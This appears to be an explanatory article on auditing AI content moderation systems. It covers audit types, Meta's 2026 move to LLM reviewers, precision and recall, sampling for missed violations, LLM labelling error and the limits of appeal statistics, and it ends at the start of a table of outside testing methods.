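# Auditing AI content moderation: methods, standards, and the market for third-party audits

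## What does it mean to audit an AI moderation system?

Content moderation means deciding what people may post, see or ask for on an online service, and enforcing those decisions. Large platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok use software for most of it, and chatbot companies put similar software around their models. Auditing an AI moderation system means checking it against a stated standard and reporting whether it does what its owner claims or what the law requires. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to pay for such an audit every year. Most other audits are voluntary, and people use the word "audit" for anything from a company's own quality control to a journalist's experiment with a handful of test accounts.

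### From upload to appeal

Suppose somebody uploads a photo with a caption to a social network. The platform first computes a hash, a short code that serves as the image's fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of files that people have already identified as illegal, mainly images of child sexual abuse. Resizing or recompressing a picture changes its hash little, so near-copies match too. The platform normally removes a matching image immediately. This method takes little computation and is fairly reliable, but it cannot detect illegal images that nobody has identified before.

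Hash matching is old. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, an essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, place it beside spam filters and keyword blacklists among the tools that platforms had for years before they turned to AI. Facebook described its use of AI against extremist material as "fairly recent" in 2017. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Senate that AI had flagged 99 percent of the Islamic State and al-Qaida content that the company removed before any person saw it. (That is a share of what Facebook removed. It gives no idea of how much Facebook missed.)

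If the photo matches nothing on the lists, it goes to the classifiers. A classifier is a model that scores how likely content is to break a rule, and a platform usually runs many, for nudity, bullying, hate speech and so on. The company sets thresholds, the scores above which the system acts. Suppose the caption scores 0.82 for bullying on a scale from 0 to 1, and the platform automatically removes posts above 0.95 and sends those between 0.70 and 0.95 to a person. This post would wait for human review. If the company lowered the upper threshold to 0.80, the system would remove the same post without anyone looking at it, although neither the rule nor the model had changed.

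Some platforms now add a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. A classifier learns a rule from thousands of labelled examples, whereas an LLM can take the written policy and the post as input and return a verdict with a reason. The company can then change the rule by editing the policy. The reason is useful to an auditor but can mislead, since it may sound plausible and still have little to do with how the model reached the verdict.

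If the post reaches a human reviewer, that person applies the same policy, usually quickly and with limited context. The platform can then remove the post, add a warning label, reduce its reach, or give the account a strike or close it. If the user appeals, a person or another model reviews the decision. Any stage can introduce errors, and later stages can correct some of them. A generous appeals process makes up for a crude classifier, but only for users who appeal.

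A chatbot's safety filter has many of the same parts as a platform's moderation system. A classifier scores the user's message, often another scores the model's answer, and the system blocks the exchange or substitutes a refusal if a score passes some threshold. But the filter has to cover what the company's own product writes as well as what users write. It works within moments in a private conversation, so there is seldom time for human review and no public post for researchers to find and count later. Developers also train the chatbot itself to refuse some requests, which makes it hard to tell from outside whether the filter or the model refused. Users rarely get a formal notice or an appeal, and most just rephrase the question.

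### The four parts of an audit

An audit has a subject, criteria for judging it, evidence the auditor gathers to compare the subject with the criteria, and a conclusion. A review that lacks any of these is not an audit, though it may still be worth reading.

For example, Meta (2022), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, published an opinion by the accounting firm EY on the figures in its Community Standards Enforcement Report for the last quarter of 2021 and the internal controls behind them. The criteria were written specifications for calculating the figures. EY drew on evidence that included what it learned about Meta's measurement processes, and concluded that Meta's statements about the controls and calculations were "fairly stated, in all material respects", the accounting profession's standard wording. EY also warned that different but acceptable ways of measuring can give materially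 different results. The opinion did not cover whether Meta's reviewers and classifiers had made the right decision on any given post.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers, used to score a model. Auditors can use benchmarks as evidence, but a score of 94 percent supports a conclusion only once someone has specified what score is good enough and on which posts. A risk assessment is an account of what might go wrong and how badly. Companies usually write their own, and an auditor may then examine whether they did it properly. A transparency report is a company's account of its own numbers. Meta says its enforcement report gives people "access to the same data we use to measure our progress internally", but readers get only totals and percentages, so they cannot check a sample of removed posts for mistakes.

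### Who does the checking

In an internal audit, the company's own staff examine the system. They can see everything, and they answer to the managers whose system they are examining. In a contracted audit, the company chooses and pays an outside firm to examine it. In an outside audit, researchers, journalists or campaigners examine the system without a contract with the company. They choose their own questions and decide what to publish, but they mostly have to rely on black-box tests, which means sending inputs to the system and studying the outputs without seeing the code, the data or the model.

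People call both contracted and outside audits "third-party", which causes confusion. The term comes from a numbering in which the first party is the company itself, the second is someone with a stake in its business, such as a customer, and the third is independent of both. If independence only means belonging to a separate organisation, an accounting firm hired by the company qualifies. A stricter reading also requires that the auditor take no money from the company and need no permission from it, as with a university lab. Some critics call contracted audits second-party because the company pays for them. Meta used the looser sense in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, which describes EY's work as an "independent, third-party assessment" and then explains why "we selected EY". Both statements can be true, but a reader who sees only the first might not realise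 that Meta chose its own auditor.

### What there is to audit

"The system passed its audit" means little until one knows which piece of it the auditor examined.

| Subject | A question for the auditor | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Are they clear, lawful and consistent? | Policy texts, instructions to reviewers |
| Single decisions | Was this removal right under the rule? | The post, its context, the notice to the user |
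| The model | How often does it err, and on whose posts? | Labelled test items, scores, thresholds |
| Published figures | Did the company count and calculate correctly? | Sampling records, recalculation |
| The organisation's processes | Does anybody act when errors rise? | Logs, staffing, interviews |

A system can do well on one row and badly on another. The rules may be good, but the model may apply them poorly in Kiswahili. A company may calculate its error rate correctly even though the rate is very high. It may also answer every appeal within a day, as its procedures require, by sending the post back to the same model that made the error.

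A review can also start on one row and work towards another. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation decisions, starts with single cases and uses them to examine the automation behind them (Oversight Board, 2024). This is a good way to discover a kind of failure but a poor way to measure how often it happens, because the Board picks cases for their importance and not at random.

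### Meta hands review to language models

Most of this could be left to specialists until 2026, when the largest social media company began replacing its human reviewers with AI and defended the change with a claim about performance.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on the outside vendors that supply reviewers. It would deploy each system only after that system had consistently outperformed existing methods. Meta reported that in early results, one system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and another caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did while cutting the rate of mistakes by more than 60 percent. User reports of the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80 percent. Meta also said coverage would grow from about 80 languages to the languages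 spoken by 98 percent of people online. The announcement included no sample sizes or methods, and companies naturally choose favorable early results to announce.

The change then went faster than "the next few years" suggests. In May Meta cut 8,000 jobs, some of them in the integrity teams that deal with abuse, according to *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the Association for Progressive Communications. In June the Financial Times reported that LLMs had already replaced half of all human review requests and that AI would handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that Meta had trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals and had told staff to switch from Google's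 Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. The switch matters to an auditor because test results for a system built on Gemini don't automatically hold when the model changes. Some insiders complained that the rollout was too quick, that the models were blocking harmless posts and that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, but Meta rejected the criticism.

In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to more AI. This seems to conflict with Meta's March page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), which states that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

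*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relays complaints that Meta employees made to the Guardian in November. They said that the AI misses nuance, particularly outside English, and takes down posts that should stay up, and that users find it harder than before to get mistakes fixed. Employees described "skeleton teams", and one who tried to reach certain teams about a problem found that they no longer existed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the newer systems on average "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10 percent more actual violations, and that people can appeal.

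The employees and the company could both be right. Average performance across all posts can improve while moderation of satire or Arabic posts gets worse. Employees also hear mostly about the cases that went wrong, so they can't reliably estimate the error rate. Learning more would require looking at the tests.

### Can an outsider check the 13 and the 10 percent?

Meta's main publications on AI moderation don't give outsiders enough information to check its figures. An outsider would need to know at least how many posts the tests covered, in which languages and under which rules, what counted as a mistake, and who decided the right answer. The March announcement predates the figures and includes none of this information. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* comes closest to describing a method. Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" and requires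 the model to meet "specific accuracy benchmarks". The page doesn't give the benchmarks or any model's results against them.

It is also unclear who the "humans" in the comparison were. If the most experienced reviewers supply the right answers, no model can outscore them, because every disagreement counts against the model. The humans who made more mistakes would then have to be other reviewers, perhaps the vendors' staff, and outscoring hurried contractors is a different achievement from outscoring experts. Meta may have used some other arrangement, but its statement doesn't make this clear. The age of the tests is uncertain too. The Financial Times reported the same figures of 13 and 10 percent in June, from what heise online calls internal tests, so either newer tests gave identical results or the "latest" ones were at least five months old.

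Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of the year is the natural place to look for confirmation. It gives precision, the share of posts Meta acted on that broke a rule, as around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram. These global averages don't separate AI decisions from human ones, and the 13 and 10 percent figures don't appear beside them.

They are also too coarse to help. Suppose human reviewers worked at 91 percent precision, meaning that 9 in every 100 removals were wrong. If models made 13 percent fewer mistakes, about 7.8 in every 100 removals would be wrong, and precision would be roughly 92.2 percent. If the models handled only half the decisions, overall precision would rise by about half a point or a little more. A shift in the mix of posts could easily produce or hide a change that small.

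Meta evaluates its own moderation decisions. It estimates precision by sampling content it has acted on and having people label it again, sometimes with two people per post and a third to break ties, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). The company seems to hold more detailed data than it publishes. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), it calculates precision separately for narrower subsets, such as single types of harm, before adding up the wrongful removals. A breakdown by AI and human decisions would probably be no harder to produce.

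Precision doesn't measure the 10 percent, because it leaves out the violations that nobody caught. Measuring those requires prevalence, which generally means the share of all content that breaks the rule. Meta instead estimates the percentage of all content views that were views of violating content, so a post that a million people saw counts far more than one that nobody opened. A little public evidence is in Meta's favour. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits LLMs with closing gaps in enforcement. However, this covers only one rule on one platform, and the explanation for the fall is Meta's own. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also announced a change in how prevalence is measured, with AI helping to measure it in later reports.

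EY's opinion doesn't help either, because it covered the end of 2021 and Meta began publishing precision only in 2025. Earlier in 2025, Meta claimed to have reduced enforcement mistakes in the United States by roughly 50 percent but didn't explain the calculation, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted at the time. Social Media Today objected to such claims on the grounds that a company that removes far less will make fewer wrongful removals whatever its accuracy. Meta promised then to publish figures on its mistakes and has since done so, and it could do the same for the 13 and the 10 percent.

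### What the EFF and the Oversight Board want

The EFF assumes that automated moderation is here to stay and grants that it can spare reviewers some dreadful work. In the second part of their essay, from July 2026, York and McSherry make eight recommendations to companies and lawmakers. They recommend that automation help human moderators rather than replace them, which is nearly the opposite of what Meta is doing. Human moderators should decide appeals. Companies should disclose when and how they use automation and regularly audit their systems for bias, especially bias affecting conflict zones, marginalised groups and "low-resource" languages, which have little training data. They should also audit their vendors. Lawmakers should not pass laws that effectively force platforms to automate.

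The essay's case rests partly on a leaked Meta document, which said that the company's terrorism classifiers wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 percent of the time. It is unclear whether that is a share of the deletions or of all nonviolent Arabic posts, which would be far worse. Either reading supports the essay's demand for a separate audit of each language, because a global average would hide such a failure. As written, however, a company could meet that demand with an internal audit that it never publishes. The criteria are also loose. The essay endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a civil-society code for moderation, which allow automated removal only with "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality and accuracy, but nobody has set a numerical threshold for that confidence.

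The Oversight Board is more positive about the technology and asks for more outside scrutiny. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, published days after the March announcement, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages. They also called for regular audits based on actual performance, independent oversight during the transition, and publication of Meta's test and red-teaming results (red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail). They offered the Board as an assessor.

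The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) opened an inquiry on 1 October into the use of LLMs as moderators. It asked the public how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a post to a person, how to prevent bias and invented output, and how to test and audit these systems. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new system, which no university lab or newspaper can match, but it depends on Meta for funding. It has promised guidance for the industry as a whole, but the announcement doesn't commit it to publishing error rates for Meta's models or to checking the 13 and 10 percent figures.

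## How are a moderation system's errors measured?

A moderation system can make two kinds of errors. It can remove a post that broke no rule, called a false positive, or leave up a post that broke one, called a false negative or a miss. Meta's claim that its models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people could refer to either kind or to both. Several standard ratios distinguish between these errors, and the same system can look very different depending on which ratio is used.

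### Four ratios from the same posts

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts and 5,000 of them break a rule. The system catches 80 percent of the violations, so it removes 4,000 posts and misses 1,000. It also wrongly removes 0.5 percent of the other 995,000 posts, or 4,975.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | right removals ÷ all removals | 4,000 ÷ 8,975 = 45% |
| Recall | right removals ÷ all violating posts | 4,000 ÷ 5,000 = 80% |
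| False positive rate | wrongful removals ÷ all harmless posts | 4,975 ÷ 995,000 = 0.5% |
| Accuracy | right decisions of both kinds ÷ all posts | 994,025 ÷ 1,000,000 = 99.4% |

More than half of the removals are wrong, even though the system leaves 99.5 percent of harmless posts alone. Harmless posts outnumber violations by 199 to 1, so even a tiny share of them is a large number. Accuracy is close to useless here because a system that removed nothing would have a higher accuracy, 99.5 percent, than this one.

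Precision also depends heavily on the mix of posts. If a vendor tested the same system on 5,000 violations and 5,000 harmless posts, the system would remove 4,000 of the violations and 25 of the harmless posts, and the vendor could truthfully advertise a precision of 99.4 percent. On the live platform, recall and the false positive rate would stay the same, provided the test posts resembled the real ones, but precision would drop to 45 percent.

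Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) measures the same mistaken removals as a share of all posts and as a share of all removals. Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram, but about one in ten of its removals was wrong. People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1 percent of 200 billion is 200 million.

Neither form counts the violations a system misses. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that Facebook removed 94 percent of the hate speech it found, while the company's own researchers estimated that it was removing less than 5 percent of all hate speech on the site. Both percentages can be true because the first excludes hate speech that Facebook didn't find. A spokeswoman objected that findings such as the researchers' estimate came from selected documents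 without context.

### Why misses are expensive to count

Estimating precision is fairly cheap, because the auditor only has to relabel a random sample of removed posts. In the example, 1,000 removals would give an estimate within about three percentage points of the truth, at the usual 95 percent confidence. (A 95 percent interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples.)

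Recall is much harder to estimate. The 1,000 missed violations are scattered among 991,025 posts that the system left up, so a random sample of 10,000 finds about ten. Each of the ten represents roughly 99 posts, which gives an estimate close to the true 1,000. But chance could easily have produced six or fifteen. An auditor who finds ten can only conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that samples of this size would contain between 4.8 and 18.4 violations on average, which corresponds to between about 475 and 1,820 misses on the whole platform. If the auditor treats the 4,000 correct removals as known, recall is somewhere between 69 and 89 percent.

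After labelling 10,000 posts, the auditor can't distinguish a system that misses one violation in nine from one that misses nearly one in three. A sample of 100,000 narrows the interval for the share of violations caught to about 77 to 83 percent. At a minute per post, labelling them takes about 1,670 hours, most of a working year for one person, and covers only one rule with one label per post.

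To measure both precision and recall, auditors also need platforms to give them removed posts. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) distinguishes samples of what users upload from samples of what remains after moderation. The second kind shows what users see, but it contains no removed posts and therefore no wrongful removals. Outside researchers mostly have to work with this kind, and they often collect posts by hashtag, which also makes the sample unrepresentative.

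### Sampling where violations are likely

An auditor who labels a simple random sample spends nearly all the time on harmless posts. The classifier's scores can help the auditor focus on posts that are more likely to be misses. Suppose 50,000 of the posts left up scored fairly high, though below the removal threshold, and include 900 of the 1,000 misses. The auditor labels 5,000 posts from this group and 5,000 from the other 941,025.

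The high-scoring half of the sample now yields about 90 violations. Each represents 10 posts, because the auditor drew one in ten. A violation from the low-scoring half would represent 188. Adding up the violations with these weights gives an estimate of total misses that is right on average, with about half the random error of a simple random sample of 10,000 posts. Without the weights, the auditor would estimate that 0.9 percent of the posts left up break the rule, when the true share is 0.1 percent.

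Pinterest has used a more elaborate version every day for over a year, according to Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Like Meta, Pinterest measures prevalence as a share of views, so it makes a post's chance of selection proportional to its views multiplied by its classifier score. A small constant added to the score keeps every post in the running. If *p* is a post's chance of selection and *y* is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, then

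estimated prevalence = sum of (views × *y* ÷ *p*) ÷ sum of (views ÷ *p*)

where both sums run over the sampled posts. For the same number of labels, Pinterest's samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, it can detect a relative change of 5 to 6.5 percent in prevalence from one week to the next.

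Dobi and colleagues tested the method's limits on simulated data. Weighting by score cut the width of the interval by 46 percent. Weighting by the fourth power of the score widened it again, by a factor of 2.9, because a handful of low-scoring posts with enormous weights dominated the result. When they made the classifier worse, the estimates stayed right on average but the intervals grew by up to 63 percent. A poor classifier therefore makes more work for the auditor without biasing the answer. However, a single audit can still miss a whole type of violation. If the classifier doesn't recognise a new slur, posts that contain it get low scores, and any one audit will probably find none of them.

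### Who decides the right answer?

All of these calculations assume that somebody knows whether a post broke the rule. The written policy is the starting point, but someone has to apply it to posts its writers didn't foresee. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy with the policy's writers at the top, followed by specially trained experts, lead reviewers, and finally ordinary reviewers and models. The experts label a "golden set" of posts and settle disputes about it. Pinterest scores all other labellers, human or machine, against this set. When the policy changes, the experts relabel the same posts so the company can see which ones the new rule affects before judging anyone by it.

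A change in the rules can therefore change a system's error rate even if the system stays the same. SMEX, a digital rights group, objects to comparisons of Meta's prevalence figures across 2025 because Meta relaxed its rules that January and then measured violations against the relaxed rules. Retraining the labellers can have a similar effect. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.09–0.11 percent at the end of 2025. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which would mean that there was no real increase in nudity.

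Auditors usually measure disagreement between two labellers with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose each marks 10 percent of posts as violations and they agree on 90 percent of all posts. Two people who marked 10 percent at random would agree on 82 percent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. When violations are rare, 90 percent agreement can therefore be mediocre.

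High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, since labellers may share a misreading of the policy. According to Tian and colleagues, low agreement suggests a vague policy or poor training, while consistent labels that contradict the experts suggest that the labellers have all misunderstood the same point.

How much people disagree depends mostly on how many hard cases the sample contains. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert labelled 120 items without seeing the labels that a crowd of annotators had given them. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3 percent of the items, for a kappa of 0.73. Agreement was 96.3 percent on items where the crowd was unanimous and 71.8 percent where it was split. Some of the disagreement was over items that favoured restricting immigration, because the expert labelled an item anti-immigrant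 only if it showed contempt for migrants as a group.

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied working moderators instead of hired annotators, using 4.3 million actions from the public moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities over five years. About one action in seven belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions. In 87 percent of disputed cases, a bot acted first and a person made the final decision, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics included the letters "tren". Many disputes were therefore corrections of crude software, not real differences of judgment. The communities were mostly political and had volunteered to publish their logs, so the one-in-seven figure may not hold for Reddit as a whole.

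Labels also depend on whether labellers apply the written rule or their own opinion. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, asked ten Arab annotators to judge each of 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, first against Facebook's Community Standards and then by their own opinion. Annotators said the post broke none of the standards in about 60 percent of their answers, and that it needed no moderation in their own opinion in 71 percent. When labellers disagree as often as in these studies, an auditor who uses one labeller per post partly measures the choice of labeller. A gap of a point or two in precision between a model and a team of reviewers could come entirely from who did the labelling. It makes sense to publish kappa beside every error rate and to report unanimous and disputed posts separately.

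### When a language model supplies the labels

Language models have made the 100,000-post sample affordable. Pinterest used to measure prevalence by having three people label each post and taking the majority vote. According to Tian and colleagues, switching to a language model cut the cost more than thirtyfold and the waiting time tenfold.

The trouble is that a labeller's own errors can swamp a rare violation. If the true prevalence is θ, and the labeller has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the measured prevalence is

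*r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

Suppose a model with a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of only 0.1 percent labels 100,000 of the 991,025 posts left up. The sample contains about 101 real violations. The model flags 191 posts, of which 91 are real violations and 100 are harmless. From that total, the auditor would conclude that the moderation system had missed about 1,890 violations and that its recall was 68 percent, when it is really 80 percent. The interval of 77 to 83 percent doesn't account for the model's labeling errors, because it covers only random sampling error.

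An auditor who knows *r* and *f* can correct the measured prevalence by subtracting *f* and dividing the result by *r* − *f*. Dobi and colleagues describe this correction but point out that estimating a very small *f* requires checking a great many harmless posts. When violations are rare, it is simpler to have people recheck every post the model flags, which in the example means 191 posts out of 100,000. The only remaining errors are then the violations the model missed, and the estimate of recall is about 82 percent.

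Dobi and colleagues scored several models from early 2026, since superseded, against expert labels and compared them with a single trained reviewer who was not an expert. On one policy, GPT-5.4's recall was 8 points lower than the reviewer's and its false positive rate was 2.7 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 points higher than the reviewer's and its false positive rate was 3.3 points higher. On F1, a score that combines precision and recall, a majority vote of three LLM calls came within 1.8 points of the reviewer on that policy and within 0.6 points on a second. A majority vote of three people beat the single reviewer by about 3 points on both policies. Pinterest keeps the absolute scores confidential, so readers can't tell how accurate the reviewer was.

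On ordinary posts, LLMs look about as consistent as people. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tested them on the social network Bluesky. The LLMs agreed with the official moderation service about rudeness on 84 to 91 percent of posts, while human moderators agreed with one another on 83 to 92 percent. These percentages, unlike kappa, are not corrected for chance agreement.

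Harder material gives worse results. Alipour and colleagues gave six LLMs a comment, the community's description and its rules, and asked whether to approve or remove it. The best model scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51 on cases that human moderators had disputed, on a scale where guessing earns about 0.5. The models were small or old by current standards, and they didn't see the conversation around the comment. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), four LLMs labelled Bengali social media posts and reached a kappa below 0.39 on hateful content and about zero on sarcasm. (This study used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labellers.)

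Chatbot filters have the same problem. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared LLM labellers on BeaverTails, a public dataset for judging whether chatbot answers are safe. Each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the samples, even when both came from the same model family.

Models can also apply the same policy differently. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave several models Bluesky's moderation policy and asked them to cite the passages behind each decision. The correlation between the rules cited by Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 was 0.87 when the two models agreed on a decision and 0.48 when they disagreed. Human judges could not resolve the disagreements because their agreement with one another was low, with a kappa of 0.27.

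These errors do the most harm when an auditor compares groups. If a model labels Arabic posts less reliably than English ones, the auditor may find a false gap in error rates between the two languages or miss a real one. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that LLM labelling errors can obscure or even reverse strong effects in research data, and that a statistically significant result can still be wrong. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because the errors are biased in one direction and don't average out.

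Measurement can also be circular. If the same model removes posts and supplies the labels used to check those decisions, its mistakes count as correct. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules. Meta didn't mention any such separation when it announced that AI would help measure prevalence. The fall in nudity on Facebook appeared in the first report after that announcement. Better enforcement may well explain the fall, but so could a new way of labelling the sample.

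### Moving the threshold

A company can reduce either kind of error by moving the threshold, but this normally increases the other kind. The middle row of the table below shows the system from the worked example. The other two rows show what might happen at a higher and a lower threshold.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Wrongful removals | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
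| Higher | 60% | 0.1% | 995 | 2,000 | 75% |
| As before | 80% | 0.5% | 4,975 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Lower | 90% | 2% | 19,900 | 500 | 18% |

The higher threshold prevents about 4,000 wrongful removals but lets through another 1,000 violations. That trade-off is probably acceptable for a rule against mild insults but not for one against bomb-making instructions. Statistics can't determine what is acceptable, so an audit needs criteria that specify how many errors of each kind to allow.

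Fewer wrongful removals alone are not evidence of a better model, as Social Media Today objected. An auditor should compare two systems at the same recall or the same false positive rate, or ask for results across the whole range of thresholds. A system that improves both recall and the false positive rate, as Meta claims for its new models, is better if both systems are tested on the same posts and labels.

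In 2025, Meta reduced mistaken removals at the expense of leaving up more harmful content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. The company then raised its thresholds for removal, sometimes required several layers of review, and switched off some of the systems that made the most mistakes. It reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by half by the end of March. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to about 0.09 percent, and Meta named its effort to reduce mistakes as one of the causes. Bullying also rose slightly, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. Because these are shares of all views on a service with billions of users, even a small increase can mean many more views of harmful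 content.

### What an average can hide

Suppose 50,000 of the 995,000 harmless posts in the example are in Arabic, and the system wrongly removes 5 percent of them, or 2,500. The other 2,475 wrongful removals are among the 945,000 posts in other languages, a rate of 0.26 percent. The false positive rate for Arabic posts is then about 19 times the rate for other posts, while the overall rate is still 0.5 percent. A random sample of 10,000 posts would include only about 500 in Arabic, too few to estimate how many Arabic violations the system misses. The auditor therefore has to sample each language separately, and the cost grows with every language.

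The best-known real example comes from internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. ISD, a research group that studies extremism, dates the documents to late 2020, and a group of 17 US media outlets began publishing stories based on them in October 2021. They are the source of the 77 percent figure that the EFF cites for wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) quotes one of the documents: "we were incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic".

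The EFF doesn't say what the 77 percent is a percentage of. If 77 percent of the deletions were wrong, precision was 23 percent. If Facebook wrongly deleted 77 percent of all nonviolent Arabic posts, the false positive rate was 77 percent, and most everyday Arabic conversation would have disappeared from the site. The first reading is far more plausible. Precision of 23 percent would still be dreadful, but the figure describes systems from 2020 and can't replace a test of the models Meta uses now.

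Other evidence points the same way but doesn't provide an error rate. A review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR found that Meta had deleted Arabic content about the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021 at a far greater rate, according to The Intercept (2022). More deletions don't necessarily mean more mistakes, because the share of posts that break a rule can differ between languages. Magdy and colleagues also collected judgments of deleted Arabic posts, and most were that the post had broken no rule. But users had submitted those posts, and people are more likely to submit a deletion they resent.

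Labels also tend to be least reliable where auditors need them most. The EFF cites a 2025 report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, that found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili datasets, partly because companies had hired few annotators who speak these languages.

### Why successful appeals are a poor guide

Counting successful appeals is not a reliable substitute for sampling. Unless users appeal at random and reviewers always decide correctly, the share of appeals that users win can differ from the share of removals that were wrong.

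In the worked example, 55 percent of removals are wrong. Suppose 10 percent of the wrongly treated users appeal, but only 2 percent of the rule-breakers do. If reviewers judged every appeal correctly, 86 percent of appeals would succeed. Now suppose the two rates are swapped because spammers use scripts to appeal every removal, while most ordinary users don't bother to appeal. Only 20 percent of appeals would then succeed, even though the system made the same errors.

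The error rate among appealed decisions can differ from the rate among all decisions. Arab News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) reports that Facebook found it had erred in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed, but this figure does not cover takedowns that nobody appealed. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2025) that it overturned around two-thirds of the decisions it reviewed. That is compatible with Meta's claim that about nine in ten removals are right, because the Centre reviewed only disputed decisions.

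The people who appeal are also unrepresentative. Gizmodo reported that 45 percent of appeals to the Oversight Board came from the United States and Canada. According to the Nigerian Tribune, only 1.7 percent came from sub-Saharan Africa in the Board's first reporting period, October 2020 to December 2021. That region may have fewer wrongful removals, but it is at least as likely that fewer people there know about the Board or expect anything from it.

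The appeals procedure also distorts the figures. According to Meta's *Appealed content* (2022), one reviewer can confirm a removal, but two must agree to restore a post. If each reviewer independently recognised a wrongful removal 80 percent of the time, only 64 percent of the wrongly removed posts under appeal would be restored. Some removals, such as those for child exploitation imagery, cannot be appealed. The appeal figures in Meta's enforcement report also exclude complaints about posts that Meta left up, so they don't measure how often it fails to remove violating posts.

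Meta warns against using appeal numbers to measure accuracy. Meta's *Restored content* adds that a restored post wasn't necessarily removed by mistake, and that posts restored in one quarter may have been appealed in the quarter before, so dividing a quarter's restorations by its appeals gives a meaningless rate.

In one of its decisions on Facebook's rule against dangerous individuals and organisations, the Oversight Board noted that public counts of restored posts lack the detail of an internal accuracy audit, and it asked for the audit figures. Facebook acknowledged that it calculates separate error rates for human moderators and for automation, but refused to give them to the Board.

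## What can outsiders find by testing from the outside?

When a company won't disclose its error rates, as Facebook wouldn't when the Oversight Board asked for them, outsiders can try to measure them. They can send test posts to a classifier, open their own accounts, collect what real users see, or report illegal posts and see how the platform responds. Such tests have repeatedly found the same faults, such as filters that flag harmless sentences because they contain the word "gay". They are much less useful for measuring how often a system errs on a platform's ordinary traffic.

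### The main techniques

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) sorts the available methods into six types. The institute, a British research body, wrote for regulators with legal powers, so its list includes reading the code, which few outsiders can do.

| Method | What the auditor does | What it can show | Main weakness for moderation |
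|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the code or a plain-English account of it | What the designers intended | Code rarely reveals what happens to actual posts |
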